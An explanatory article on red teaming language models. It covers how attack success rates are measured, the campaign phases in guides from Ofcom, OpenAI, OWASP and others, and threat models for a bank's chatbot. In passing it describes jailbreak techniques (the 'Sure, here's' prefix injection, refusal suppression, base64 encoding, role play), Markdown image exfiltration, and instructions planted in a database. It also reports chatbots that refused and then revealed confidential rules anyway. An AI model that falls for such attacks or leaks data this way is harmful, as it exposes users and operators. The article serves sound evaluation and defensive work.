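# Red teaming language models: the phases of a campaign and the reliability of attack success rates

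## What red teaming a language model means and what an attack success rate counts

Red teaming a language model means attacking it to find out whether someone can make it behave in ways its developer forbids. The attacker, a person or another program, writes prompts (the text that goes into the model) meant to draw out material such as instructions for a crime or somebody's private data, and then examines the responses. The aim is to find failures before others do, so that the developer can fix them. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red teaming more broadly, as any systematic search by dedicated people for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. In AI, this often means searching for inputs that induce undesirable behaviour.

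The target is the system under attack, which may be a bare model or a finished product with filters, tools and standing instructions around the model. A campaign is one red teaming effort with a defined scope. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a test of one particular model or system, or of one issue of interest. Campaigns traditionally produced qualitative findings, such as a list of weaknesses and the attacks that exposed them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that campaigns increasingly also produce an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of attacks, or of attack goals, that count as successful.

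### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red team" to the colours of Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used the same colours in its Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, according to the paper, the US National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators to search classified computer systems for weaknesses that a real intruder would use, and the practice then spread through computer security. Microsoft founded an AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team at first worked mainly on conventional security holes and on inputs that evade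 older machine-learning models.

Much of the vocabulary and division of labour in red teaming language models comes from two papers from 2022, although the models in them are long obsolete.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an automated attack. One model wrote questions, the target (a chatbot with 280 billion parameters) answered them, and a classifier trained to recognise offensive text graded the answers. The researchers first had the question-writer continue a list of questions to ask someone. Half a million questions generated this way drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, for a total of 18,444 failures. The researchers then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when a question provoked an offensive reply, and the rate rose above 40% against the same chatbot. But the new questions were repetitive,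 and 78% of them contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

Later that year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) described red teaming done by people. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks in open-ended conversations with an AI assistant. At each turn, a worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered the concept too complex and subjective, and relied on the workers' judgement. Around 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks, so the data mostly record what a few prolific people tried and how well they thought it worked. Calculating a success rate from these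 ratings would also require deciding which ones count as a success, such as whether a 2 does.

The US government took up the term in October 2023, when President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order defined AI red-teaming as organised testing to find weaknesses in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that this definition was broader than the usual one in security, because the testing need not concern security or even be adversarial. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) called the definition "strikingly vague" because it left open who besides the developers should take part, what resources they should have and how the results should be documented. The paper's survey of six public exercises and the research literature found no consensus on scope, structure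 or criteria.

The definition is also no longer in force, because the Trump administration revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). In April 2025, ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, registered a project for a technical specification on AI red teaming, including definitions.

People still disagree about what AI red teaming should have kept from earlier kinds of red teaming. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues for treating it as a specialised branch of security red teaming, because security teams have mature methods, AI teams know the models, and each lacks what the other has. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking, which should question a plan before anyone builds anything, and that AI companies have narrowed it to probing finished models. They may well be right about what was lost, but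 success rates come from the narrower activity of attacking an existing model.

### How red teaming differs from a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed list of prompts that testers put to every model in the same form, usually with automatic scoring. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a report by Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator, describes red teaming as tailored to one target, with testers able to change their prompts as results come in. Suppose a tester notices that deliberate misspellings get a forbidden request past a chatbot's filter. She will try more misspellings, on other topics, until she knows how widely the weakness applies, whereas in a benchmark she would continue to the next item. A large advantage of benchmarks is that their results can be compared across models, because every model gets the same prompts. Ofcom lists the difficulty of comparing results among the limitations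 of red teaming.

Red teaming can also find harms that a benchmark misses, because a benchmark measures only harms that somebody has already thought of and written prompts for. New abilities can bring harms that nobody has listed yet. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who had tested more than 100 products at Microsoft, made "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" one of their eight lessons. They wondered, for example, whether a persuasive model could run a scam by itself. They wrote a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety training, which assured the model that no user would be harmed. They then built a proof of concept for an automated scammer by connecting the model to speech software so that it could hold a spoken conversation. Ahmad and colleagues describe another behavior that few people would have thought to include in a benchmark. Testers of the voice mode of GPT-4o, an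 OpenAI model, found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the voice of the person talking to it.

Programs now routinely write the attacks and grade the responses, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that the more automated approaches to red teaming are hard to tell apart from safety benchmarking. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) observe in *CART* that automated red teaming often replays a fixed set of prompts, scores the responses and stops, which is effectively benchmarking. Their own system, built at Microsoft Research, adapts as it runs. One model writes a test, the target responds, another model judges the response, and the result influences which kind of risk the system tries next. It found more failures than plain replay on every target where they could compare the two. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking agent intended to adapt to any target as a "drop-in" red teamer.

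OpenAI also uses what its human testers find to build automated evaluations, which it can repeat on later models. Because red-teaming discoveries can become part of a benchmark in this way, a study's label is a poor guide to what its numbers mean. It is more useful to ask whether the testers fixed the prompts in advance or chose them in response to the target's failures. Zhang and colleagues use a search that concentrates on areas where it is already finding failures, so they warn that its failure rate does not estimate how often the target fails in ordinary use.

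### One attack, step by step

An ASR is calculated from individual verdicts. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a verdict is reached with the example of someone asking a model to write fake news.

The plain request, "write a fake news headline about a car maker", is the base prompt. It states the goal of the attack without any trickery, and a cautious target may refuse it. The red teamer therefore turns it into an attack by rewriting or extending it. One of the simplest methods that Chouldechova and colleagues mention is to add a sentence telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's". The red teamer then sends the attack to the target, which runs under particular settings, such as how random its answers are. In Wan and colleagues' example, the response is an obviously joking headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza, with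 a note that the story is false.

A grader, which can be a person or an automated system, then decides whether the attack succeeded by applying a written rule called the success criterion. The grader compares the response with the base prompt to check whether the attacker got what the original request asked for. It records 1 for success and 0 for failure.

For the pizza-powered Tesla the verdict depends on who is grading:

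- A word list that searches for phrases of refusal finds none, and so it returns a 1.
- A safety classifier may return either verdict, depending on whether misinformation is among the categories of harm it covers.
- An LLM judge, which is a language model with instructions to grade, may also go either way. It depends on whether those instructions cover this sort of content.
- A person may decide that the joke could not plausibly hurt anyone and return a 0.

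None of these graders need be malfunctioning. They apply different criteria to the same sentence, and often nobody has written the criterion down.

### Adding up the verdicts

A campaign that is to end in a rate repeats these steps for a whole test suite, the fixed collection of base prompts or attacks on which the testers compute the result. In the simplest design each base prompt gets one attempt and one response. The outcome is the one-shot ASR:

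ASR = (1/n) × [J(R₁, P₁) + J(R₂, P₂) + … + J(Rₙ, Pₙ)]

Here n is the number of base prompts, Pᵢ is the i-th base prompt, Rᵢ is the target's response to the attack made from it, and J is the grader's verdict, 1 or 0. With 100 base prompts and 40 successes, the sum has forty ones and sixty zeros:

ASR = (40 × 1 + 60 × 0) / 100 = 0.40, or 40%.

If the testers send the base prompts unchanged, the same formula gives a baseline for how often the target complies with a plain request.

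The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the usual figure counts goals, meaning base prompts, rather than attacks. In the one-shot case this makes no difference, because each goal gets one attack. It matters a good deal when a study makes several attempts at each goal, and researchers then need a rule for combining the verdicts on those attempts into one.

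The 40% depends on three choices: the hundred base prompts, the single attempt for each, and the grader. Changing any one of them may change the figure, even if the model stays the same.

The 40% measured on those hundred prompts is an estimate of the true success probability, which is the rate the testers would find with a perfect grader over all the prompts and conditions they care about. They cannot observe this rate directly. They need a threat model to specify those prompts and conditions, and without one it is unclear what the 40% estimates. A threat model states who attacks, with what goals, access and resources, and what counts as success.

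### What people do with the number

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red teaming papers and found that 66 report an attack success rate (ASR). Researchers use the ASR to argue that one model is more vulnerable than another, that one attack method is better than another, or that a fix has made a system safer.

Each of these arguments goes beyond the count itself. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team that tries a new jailbreak and an older one on the same system and gets success rates of 65% and 40%. The new method succeeded more often in those tests, as judged by the grader, but calling it superior is a claim about attacks nobody has yet made. They compare this to a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug and 40% on the standard treatment are alive after three years. Doctors would reject the comparison if the researchers had actually followed one group for two years and the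 other for three. They argue that such mismatched comparisons are common in red teaming.

A drop in the attack success rate after a repair does not prove that the repair worked. Suppose a developer adds a filter and the rate falls from 40% to 10%. The drop could also have come from using prompts in the second round that were easier for the model to refuse, or a grader that was stricter about what counts as a successful attack.

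Some campaigns don't need a rate. If the goal is to find out whether a target can leak a customer's private data at all, a single leaked record is enough to show that it can. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt red teaming used as this kind of "existence proof" from their criticism.

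## The phases that published guides agree on

Every red teaming campaign involves planning, carrying out the plan and dealing with the results, whether it ends in a percentage or a single leaked record. Several organisations have published guides since 2024, each with its own list of steps. Five of these lists follow roughly the same order, although the guides are meant for quite different readers.

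Ofcom wrote for online services such as social media platforms, after interviewing experts, talking to firms and taking part in exercises. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI organises campaigns for outside experts. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), describe the four steps they found in most red teaming of generative AI. Their study was a project of the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) is written for managers who develop or provide AI systems and has the longest list, with 15 steps in three processes. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, lists 11 activities in its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025).

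The table sorts all these steps under six headings. No single guide uses exactly these six.

| Phase | Ofcom | Ahmad and colleagues (OpenAI) | Singh and colleagues (Data & Society) | Japan AI Safety Institute | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and scope | Step 1: form the team, set objectives | Steps 1–3: choose the people, the model versions, and the interfaces and instructions | Steps 1–2: gather critical thinkers, give them access | Steps 1–5: decide, budget, plan, prepare the test environment, agree whom to alert | Activities 1–3: scope, gather resources, schedule |
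| Build attacks | Step 2: develop prompts | No separate step | Part of step 3 | Steps 6–7: risk scenarios, then attack scenarios | Part of activity 2: data sets and attack tools |
| Run them | Step 2: enter the prompts | No separate step | Step 3: elicit undesirable behaviour | Steps 8–10: attack, keep records, clean up | Activity 4 |
| Grade and analyse | Step 3 | Step 4: synthesise the data | Step 4: analyse the evidence | Step 11 | No separate activity |
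| Report and fix | Step 4: act on the findings, perhaps publish | Step 4 turns findings into evaluations | Step 4: mitigate misbehaviour | Steps 12–14: two reports, then an improvement plan | Activities 5–9: report, debrief, correct, assign repairs, review |
| Retest | Not a step, but among ten good practices | Not a step | Step 4: test future models | Step 15 | Activities 10–11 |

The Japanese guide is the most explicit about what each phase involves. Planning starts with a proposal to senior management that gives the purpose, schedule and estimated cost. The red team then studies diagrams of the system and any existing defences, and decides what to test. Before the first attack, everyone agrees on whom to alert if the team finds something serious.

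The guide divides the building of attacks into a risk scenario, which describes what could go wrong with the specific system being tested, and an attack scenario, which describes how somebody could bring it about. For a chatbot that looks things up in a company database, the risk scenario might be that it reveals customers' details, and the attack scenario might be that an outsider plants instructions in the database for the chatbot to follow.

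During the attacks, the testers keep detailed records, partly so that they can repeat a successful attack after the flaw is fixed. When they finish, they ask the system's managers to close temporary accounts and restore any defences relaxed for the test. The red team writes a first report on what it did and what worked. The managers then write a second report that adds the likely effect on the business. If the testers find something urgent, they report it immediately.

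### A campaign on eating-disorder content

Ofcom works through one fictional campaign and estimates the labour for each part. In the example, a large social media service used mostly by children is thinking of adding a chatbot that produces text and images, and wants to know whether the chatbot will generate harmful content about eating disorders.

The service forms a team from its own staff and brings in an outside specialist in child safety and eating disorders. The team agrees on a definition and uses Ofcom's draft guidance to collect examples of content that does and does not meet it. It looks at incidents elsewhere on the service and asks the company that built the underlying model about weaknesses found in earlier tests. It decides to cover anorexia, bulimia and binge eating disorder.

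Next, the team invents user personas. One is a child who comes across the material by accident while asking about exercise, food or celebrities. Another already has an eating disorder and looks for the material by using code words or asking for help joining online communities. The team then adds personas of other ages and genders.

The testers write the first prompts by hand. Some prompts use the "Sure, here's" trick, which Ofcom calls prefix injection. Others use refusal suppression, which tells the model not to use the usual wording of a refusal. A language model then produces slight variations of these prompts until there are 10,000, and the team sends them all to the chatbot.

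Text and image classifiers grade the responses. The team calculates an overall attack success rate and separate rates for each type of content and attack technique. The separate rates are the useful ones, because they show that the chatbot is more prone to produce distressing images than distressing text and that asking it to play a role works particularly well. The service therefore adds input filters aimed at role play and stronger output filters for images, and delays the launch until they are in place. It shares its report with the model's developer and with groups that support people with eating disorders.

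Ofcom's estimate assumes that this is the service's first campaign. A person-day is one person working for one day.

| Phase | Who works on it | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble the team | AI specialist and harm specialist, 5 days each | 10 |
| Set objectives and scope | The same two, 6 days each | 12 |
| Develop scenarios | The same two and a technologist, 7 days each | 21 |
| Run the attacks | AI specialist and 10 technologists, 5 days each | 55 |
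| Analyse the results | AI specialist, harm specialist and a technologist, 10 days each | 30 |
| Draft the report | The same three, 5 days each | 15 |
| Total | 12 people | 143 |

Running the attacks takes 55 of the 143 person-days, or 38%. The team spends another 43 before sending the first prompt and 45 after receiving the last response. If the phases follow one another without a break, the campaign lasts 38 working days, a little under eight weeks. Ofcom learned that exercises by Google's AI red team take a similar time, typically between one and a half and three months.

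The 30 days of analysis are only plausible because software does most of the grading. At one minute per response, a person would need 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour days, to read all 10,000, before comparing techniques or checking doubtful cases. One of Ofcom's interviewees said that red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content, so the service would need at least nine readers to stay below it. Classifiers avoid this problem, but they also make mistakes. One developer told Ofcom that its classifiers had mistaken pictures of belly buttons for sexual content.

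Ofcom's estimate excludes the cost of computing, which it expects to be minor for most services. It puts the minimum hardware at four A100s (a type of processor for AI work). The estimate also excludes the cost of the new filters, because that depends on what the campaign finds.

The plan does not include a retest either. Elsewhere in the same report, Ofcom recommends that firms run a new assessment after every major change, ideally before and after they add safety measures. But in the fictional campaign, the service can launch once it has installed its filters, without testing whether role play still works. Repeating the attacks and the analysis at the original rates would add 85 person-days, more than half the cost of the whole first campaign, although Ofcom expects repeat exercises to be cheaper.

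The total is hard to verify because no firm publishes the full cost of a campaign, and Ofcom itself asked readers whether its figures matched real exercises. The best comparison in its report is OpenAI's testing of GPT-4, for which 50 outside experts each spent 10 to 40 hours, apparently at about $100 an hour. That comes to $50,000 to $200,000 and 500 to 2,000 hours, or roughly 60 to 250 eight-hour person-days, a range that includes Ofcom's 143. But the OpenAI figures count only the experts' time, not the work of the staff who planned the testing and analysed the findings. Some campaigns involve far more people. Meta used 350, about 20 of them from an internal team, to red team Llama 2.

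### Where the guides differ

The number of phases in a guide means very little, because even a single guide can give two different counts. Ofcom describes four steps, then estimates costs for six phases of the same work. OWASP's guide gives beginners eight steps at the start and later lists 11 activities.

OWASP also has a "blueprint" with four phases, and these are something else entirely. They are layers of the system under test:

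- The model layer covers the bare model, including its biases and its trained-in refusals.
- The implementation layer covers what the developer has put around the model, such as standing instructions, filters and the documents it can consult.
- The system layer covers the remaining software, including components from outside suppliers.
- The runtime layer covers what happens when people and other AI systems deal with the product, for instance whether staff rely on it too much.

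OWASP notes that testers won't carry out these phases simultaneously or even in sequence, because the work is spread over the life of a model, from acquiring it to running it for customers. A team uses the layers to decide where to attack and the 11 activities to decide in what order to work. A team testing the system layer, for example, still has to scope, schedule, execute, report and retest.

The choice of layer can change an attack success rate. OWASP mentions a weakness involving images in Markdown, a simple formatting language. An attacker gets the model to write an image link with private data in the address, and the data leaks when the chat window tries to load the image. A test of the model alone would count the attack as a success once the model had written the link, but in the finished product another component may block the attack by removing suspicious addresses. OWASP therefore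 advises testers to check whether weaknesses they find in the model also appear in the actual system.

OWASP has since moved closer to the other guides. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page announces a new *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* with an "eight-phase methodology". NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, listed the phases on 1 July 2026, when the draft was open for public comment. This time they run in chronological order:

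1. Planning and scoping.
2. Reconnaissance and fingerprinting, which includes working out from a system's refusals which family of models it uses.
3. Surface mapping, a survey of every point where an attacker could reach or influence the system.
4. Exploitation, meaning the attacks themselves.
5. Persistence and escalation.
6. Post-exploitation and impact.
7. Evaluation and reporting.
8. Post-engagement and remediation, in which successful attacks become tests that run again automatically when the software changes.

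The beginning and end of this list closely match the common sequence, but the middle comes from computer security. In the fifth phase, for example, testers examine whether a compromise can outlast a chat session by corrupting an AI agent's memory. None of the other four guides has a step for this. The step makes sense for an agent with memory and tools, but much less for a chatbot that starts afresh with each conversation.

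OpenAI's list is also unusual, because it omits the testing itself. Three of the four steps that Ahmad and colleagues name come before testing begins. This reflects a division of labour in which outside experts write and send the attacks, while the company chooses the experts, the version of the model they see and the instructions they get.

The guides also differ in who grades the responses and when. OpenAI asks each red teamer to document her findings as she works, which makes the attacker the first grader. A typical entry has the prompt and the response, the category of problem, a risk level on a set scale and notes on how she chose that level. In Ofcom's example, classifiers grade everything after the attacks are over. Both arrangements fit the same row of the table, but they produce different kinds of evidence. A tester who grades as she works knows what she was trying to elicit and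 can pursue a near miss at once, while a later grader can apply one criterion to every response, which suits a success rate better.

In the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide, testers do some of the grading while they are still building attacks. The guide divides step 8, the attacks, into three parts. In the first, testers try individual prompts on the model, often with automated tools that scan many known methods. The institute warns that these scans produce many false positives (failed attacks that the tool marks as successful), so experts treat the results as candidates and check them by hand.

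In the second part, the testers decide what the model would have to write to do damage further along in the system, then work backwards to a prompt. For example, if the model writes database queries, they need a prompt that makes it write a harmful one. In the third part, they enter the prompt into the complete system and see whether the harm occurs. The institute regards the prepared attacks as only a starting point. If a response suggests a new weakness, the testers change the scenario or write another attack. A team may therefore go from running attacks back to building them many times before it writes a report.

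Readers need to know at which point in this loop a success rate was calculated. A rate from the first automated scan would include the false positives. By the end, the testers have kept attacks because they worked, so a rate calculated then would probably be much higher than the rate for everything they tried.

### How much the agreement is worth

The five guides' rough agreement on a sequence gives it only limited support, because the sequence would suit almost any kind of test. A company checking its warehouse locks would also plan, try the doors, write up the results, repair the faulty locks and try them again. The Japanese guide's reading list includes a technical guide to security testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that is not specific to language models.

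The guides also draw on one another. The same reading list includes material from OpenAI, Anthropic and OWASP, and the institute says it wrote the guide with "international alignment" in mind. The five lists were therefore not developed independently. They show that people in the field share a vocabulary for organising a campaign, which is useful, but they are weak evidence that campaigns organised this way find more failures than others.

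The guides agree on the order of the phases but not on what each phase involves. Two teams could go through all six phases and still differ in how many prompts they send, how many times they try each one, and what they count as success. Ofcom, whose four steps are among the simplest, cautions that there is no single, formulaic approach.

### What practitioners describe

Singh and colleagues studied red teaming in practice through 26 semi-structured interviews and by observing three public red-teaming events. The early steps they describe are less thorough than those in the guides. Organisers gather a group, give it access and invite it to find undesirable behaviour, but these steps don't require anyone to write down beforehand what counts as undesirable. The researchers treat the question of who gets to define it as unresolved.

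They found that people mostly elicit bad behaviour by prompting, either by hand or with automated tools. Practitioners who had done red teaming in other fields often objected to calling this red teaming, because they thought it ignored lessons from those fields. Military and security red teams examine the people and routines around a system as well as the system itself. Singh and colleagues agree with these critics. They value prompting, but argue that red teaming should also examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that will use it. They add that participants in the public events could judge only systems that companies had already built, and had no direct say in the design.

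Interviews with 26 people can show a range of practices and complaints, but not how common each one is. People who agree to talk about red teaming may well also take it more seriously than those who don't.

Ofcom's interviews suggest that practice is most likely to fall short of the guides in the last two phases, fixing and retesting. Experts told the regulator that firms can find it difficult to add safeguards after a campaign, and that some may skip this step in their eagerness to launch. One expert said that firms are less likely to fix a weakness that appears only after a long exchange, such as one of more than 20 turns, because ordinary users rarely behave that way. Many developers carry out one comprehensive round of testing before release, while others repeat it during development and after launch. Ofcom does not say how many people it interviewed, so these accounts are better treated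 as warnings than as evidence of how common the problems are.

The Japanese guide, which has 15 steps, also does not require a company to repeat the original attacks on the repaired system. The red team disbands once management has approved the improvement plan, before the follow-up in step 15. That follow-up may consist of inspecting settings or reviewing documents, with new attacks only "if necessary".

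### Work on international standards

When Ofcom published its report in July 2024, the industry had no agreed standard for red teaming. ISO/IEC is now preparing two technical specifications.

The first, ISO/IEC 42119-7 (*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*), is the red-teaming project registered in April 2025. It is to cover all types of AI system and describe how to choose objectives and attack routes, plan and carry out an assessment, and report the findings. Where appropriate, its methods will follow the existing ISO/IEC 29119 series of standards. In August 2026 ISO/IEC still listed the project as an approved work item, an early stage before the committee circulates a draft for comment.

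The second, ISO/IEC 42119-8 (*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*), covers how to assess the quality, including the safety, of systems that generate text from text prompts. It treats red teaming as one method alongside benchmarking. ISO/IEC says a working group had prepared a draft by June 2026, but the project was officially at the same early stage as its companion.

The proposal for 42119-8 describes methods as "fragmented today" and applied with little consistency. The standard is meant to make assessments reproducible and their results easier to compare, but the proposal rules out specific quantitative requirements, such as a minimum number of prompts.

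Some developers told Ofcom that a prescriptive standard could lock in one approach while the field is still young, which is a reason to be cautious about such numbers. But without any numbers, two very different tests could both conform. A single changed verdict moves the attack success rate by five percentage points in a campaign with 20 base prompts, but by only a hundredth of a point in one with 10,000.

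The proposal also restricts red teaming to attacks through prompts. It excludes data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data, and model inversion, which tries to recover that data from the model's behaviour. OWASP's guide includes poisoning, so two teams following these documents could both report that they had red teamed the same product when only one had tested for poisoning.

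A standard could still help by making testers disclose their choices. For AI agents, OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* asks testers to set minimum coverage in advance, stating which layers they will test, how deeply and with how many test cases. They should then list the threats they left untested, on the principle that "coverage gaps are findings". A rate from 20 prompts would still not be comparable with a rate from 10,000, but readers would know how many prompts each rate was based on.

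## Setting the scope and defining success

Before writing any prompts, a red team has to decide which harms to look for, whose attacks to imitate, who will carry them out, which version of the target they may use, and what will count as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that mistakes at this stage are often impossible to correct later unless the team has logged its results in great detail.

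### Working back from the harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start with the real-world damage an attack could do rather than a favourite method of attack. The team identifies which kinds of damage are realistic by asking what the system can do and where people use it, then works backwards to the ways someone could cause them.

A system's abilities determine which attacks are worth trying. Larger models can often read base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols, so they may follow a forbidden request written that way. A small model that can't read base64 can't follow the request, so testing it for this weakness would probably waste time.

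The setting matters at least as much. The same model could help a novelist with a plot or summarise patients' medical records, and a failure with the records could do far more damage.

A campaign that only tries jailbreaks would miss harmful content that ordinary users get by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is probably worse than an attacker tricking the system into producing the same content. In some operations, the Microsoft team played users in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one, to see how a chatbot would respond.

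### Open-ended or targeted search

Ahmad and colleagues suggest giving each area of testing a starting hypothesis that answers the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" How closely testers must stick to it depends on the campaign. When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions. More structured campaigns may fix the subjects, the threat models and the format of the findings in advance.

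Feffer and colleagues found a trade-off in the six exercises they surveyed, most of them run by AI companies. Specific instructions steer testers towards problems the organisers already had in mind, while vague ones can produce findings that matter little in real use. Vague instructions also don't guarantee variety. In one exercise, testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

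An open-ended search is a good way to find out what can go wrong, but a poor basis for a success rate. Testers try whatever attacks they find interesting or easy, so it is hard to say what population those attacks represent. A team can explore first and then run a targeted test on what it finds.

### Attackers and testers

Researchers disagree about what a realistic attacker can do. Feffer and colleagues found that some papers assume an attacker who can only send prompts, while others assume one who can tamper with the training data or who has enough computing power to search for strings of characters that break the model's defences.

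The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends listing where an attacker might get in, such as over the internet, from an office or inside a data centre. The team would normally use black-box testing for an outsider on the internet, meaning that testers know nothing about the system's internal workings. It may use white-box testing, in which testers can see the design, for an insider. White-box testing can check more of the defences, but some of its successes may depend on knowledge that no outsider has.

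The choice of testers also affects which weaknesses a campaign finds. In the six exercises, the testers were hand-picked experts, crowds of paid workers or event visitors, or language models. The crowds had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and mostly attacked areas where success came easily, so harder ones may have gone untested. Experts explored in more depth, but organisers can be biased in choosing them. When language models did the testing, the classifiers that graded the replies were trained on existing collections of offensive text, which cover only some kinds of offence. Feffer and colleagues found no exercise that gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and generous resources, a combination they think might produce more variety.

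OpenAI matches its testers to the likely harms. For GPT-4 it prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it focused more on misleading images and bias. Experts may also have to grade the responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues had them assess content that neither the team nor a language model could evaluate, and name medicine and cybersecurity as fields where LLM judges are less reliable.

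The Japanese guide says that whoever plans and conducts the attacks must be independent of the manager responsible for the system. Feffer and colleagues warn that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicting interests. External teams may be more willing to recommend it, but often have no power to enforce it. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The teams may not have been independent enough, or the companies may have judged that they could fix the problems.

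### Levels of access

Ahmad and colleagues describe four versions of a target that testers might use. The versions differ in their mitigations, the measures meant to prevent harm, such as refusals in the model and filters around it.

| Version of the target | What a result can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no mitigations | Early signs of what the model is able to do | How safe the product will be, or the full extent of the model's abilities |
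| Before release, partial mitigations | Whether some model-level measures, such as refusals, work | How safe the product will be once it has its other protections |
| Before release, model and system mitigations | Whether some filters and other system-level measures also work | The effect of any monitoring or enforcement that starts only at launch |
| After release | How the complete product behaves, including its tools and enforcement | Problems in time to fix them before users have access |

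If a model without mitigations explains how to make a poison, that is evidence of what the model can do, but not of what customers could get from the finished product, because a filter might block the answer. If testers fail to get the recipe, that is only weak evidence that the model can't produce it. Models at this stage haven't yet been trained to follow instructions, so they are harder to use and generally less helpful, and testers may miss abilities that become obvious after that training.

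A success against a version with all its mitigations is much stronger evidence of a real problem, although the measured success rate may still be higher than attackers could achieve after launch. Suppose a tester needs 50 attempts to get a forbidden answer, and after launch the company will suspend any account that makes ten suspicious requests. The test would record a success that an attacker with a single account could not repeat.

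Even a test on the live system may not reproduce live conditions. The Japanese guide notes that testing can slow the service and set off alarms, so a team may ask the operators to suspend some protections temporarily. The team would then be attacking a weaker system than a real attacker would face. The guide suggests testing instead in a staging or development environment, which is separate from the live system, but warns that results there may differ.

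### The three parts of a threat model

Chouldechova and colleagues put these decisions into a formal threat model, which they write as M = (s, D, C):

- **s is the success criterion.** It takes a response R and the base prompt P, and gives s(R; P) = 1 if the response is a case of the undesirable behaviour and 0 if it is not.
- **D is the distribution of attack goals.** It specifies which forbidden requests are of interest and how likely each one is.
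- **C is the conditions.** These include the attacker's resources, information and constraints, and the method of attack.

With one attempt per goal, the true success probability is

α = probability that s(R; P) = 1,

where P is a base prompt drawn at random from D, and R is the target's response to the attack under conditions C.

A team can rarely apply s directly. If the rule comes from a company's policy, s is the verdict an expert would reach after properly considering whether a response breaks the rule. The team uses a grader J in place of s and a test suite in place of D. If either substitute is a bad match, the measured rate is a poor estimate of α.

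A criterion can be precise and still useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A grader could apply this rule without error, but the resulting rate would not measure safety.

### A bank's chatbot

*I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable* (Leal, 2026) describes attacks on 24 models set up as a bank's customer-service assistants. Leal, who works for the outsourcing company TELUS Digital, got success rates from 1% to more than 64%. One model revealed what looked like confidential rules for scoring borrowers, including the weight given to payment history. Others declined to help and then gave the information anyway.

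A bank worried about this could fill in the threat model as follows:

| Part | The bank's choice |
|---|---|
| s | The response reveals a lending rule that is in the bank's confidential manual and not on its public website |
| D | Requests that a fraudster would make to get a false loan application approved, in proportions estimated by the bank's fraud investigators |
| C | An outsider with an ordinary customer account, no inside knowledge and up to 20 messages per conversation, attacking the complete chatbot with its filters on |

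The conditions need more care when the attacker is a program. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services (2026)* includes instructions for an attacking model that writes a new prompt after each reply. The model receives the original question, the target's response, and the judge's verdict and reasoning. A real fraudster would have the question and the response, but not a judge's explanation of why the last attempt failed. If the bank used this method, its conditions should mention that the attacker receives the judge's feedback.

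This threat model covers only leaks. Bad financial advice would need a separate criterion, and the bank could not just take one from a general safety test. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons accepts specialised advice, including financial advice, if it comes with a disclaimer. The rules for a regulated firm may be stricter. The researchers' own list of risks is for investment firms and capital markets, not consumer banking, but their results suggest that the problem is serious. General-purpose safety filters missed most of the listed risks when tested on red-teaming conversations.

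### What a vague criterion does later

Now suppose the bank had written only that the chatbot "must not help fraudsters with lending rules". It sends 100 attacks, one for each base prompt, and gets these invented results:

| What the chatbot did | Responses |
|---|---|
| Refused and revealed nothing | 60 |
| Refused, then revealed a confidential rule anyway | 12 |
| Revealed a confidential rule without refusing | 8 |
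| Made up a rule that the bank does not have | 15 |
| Repeated a rule from the public website | 5 |

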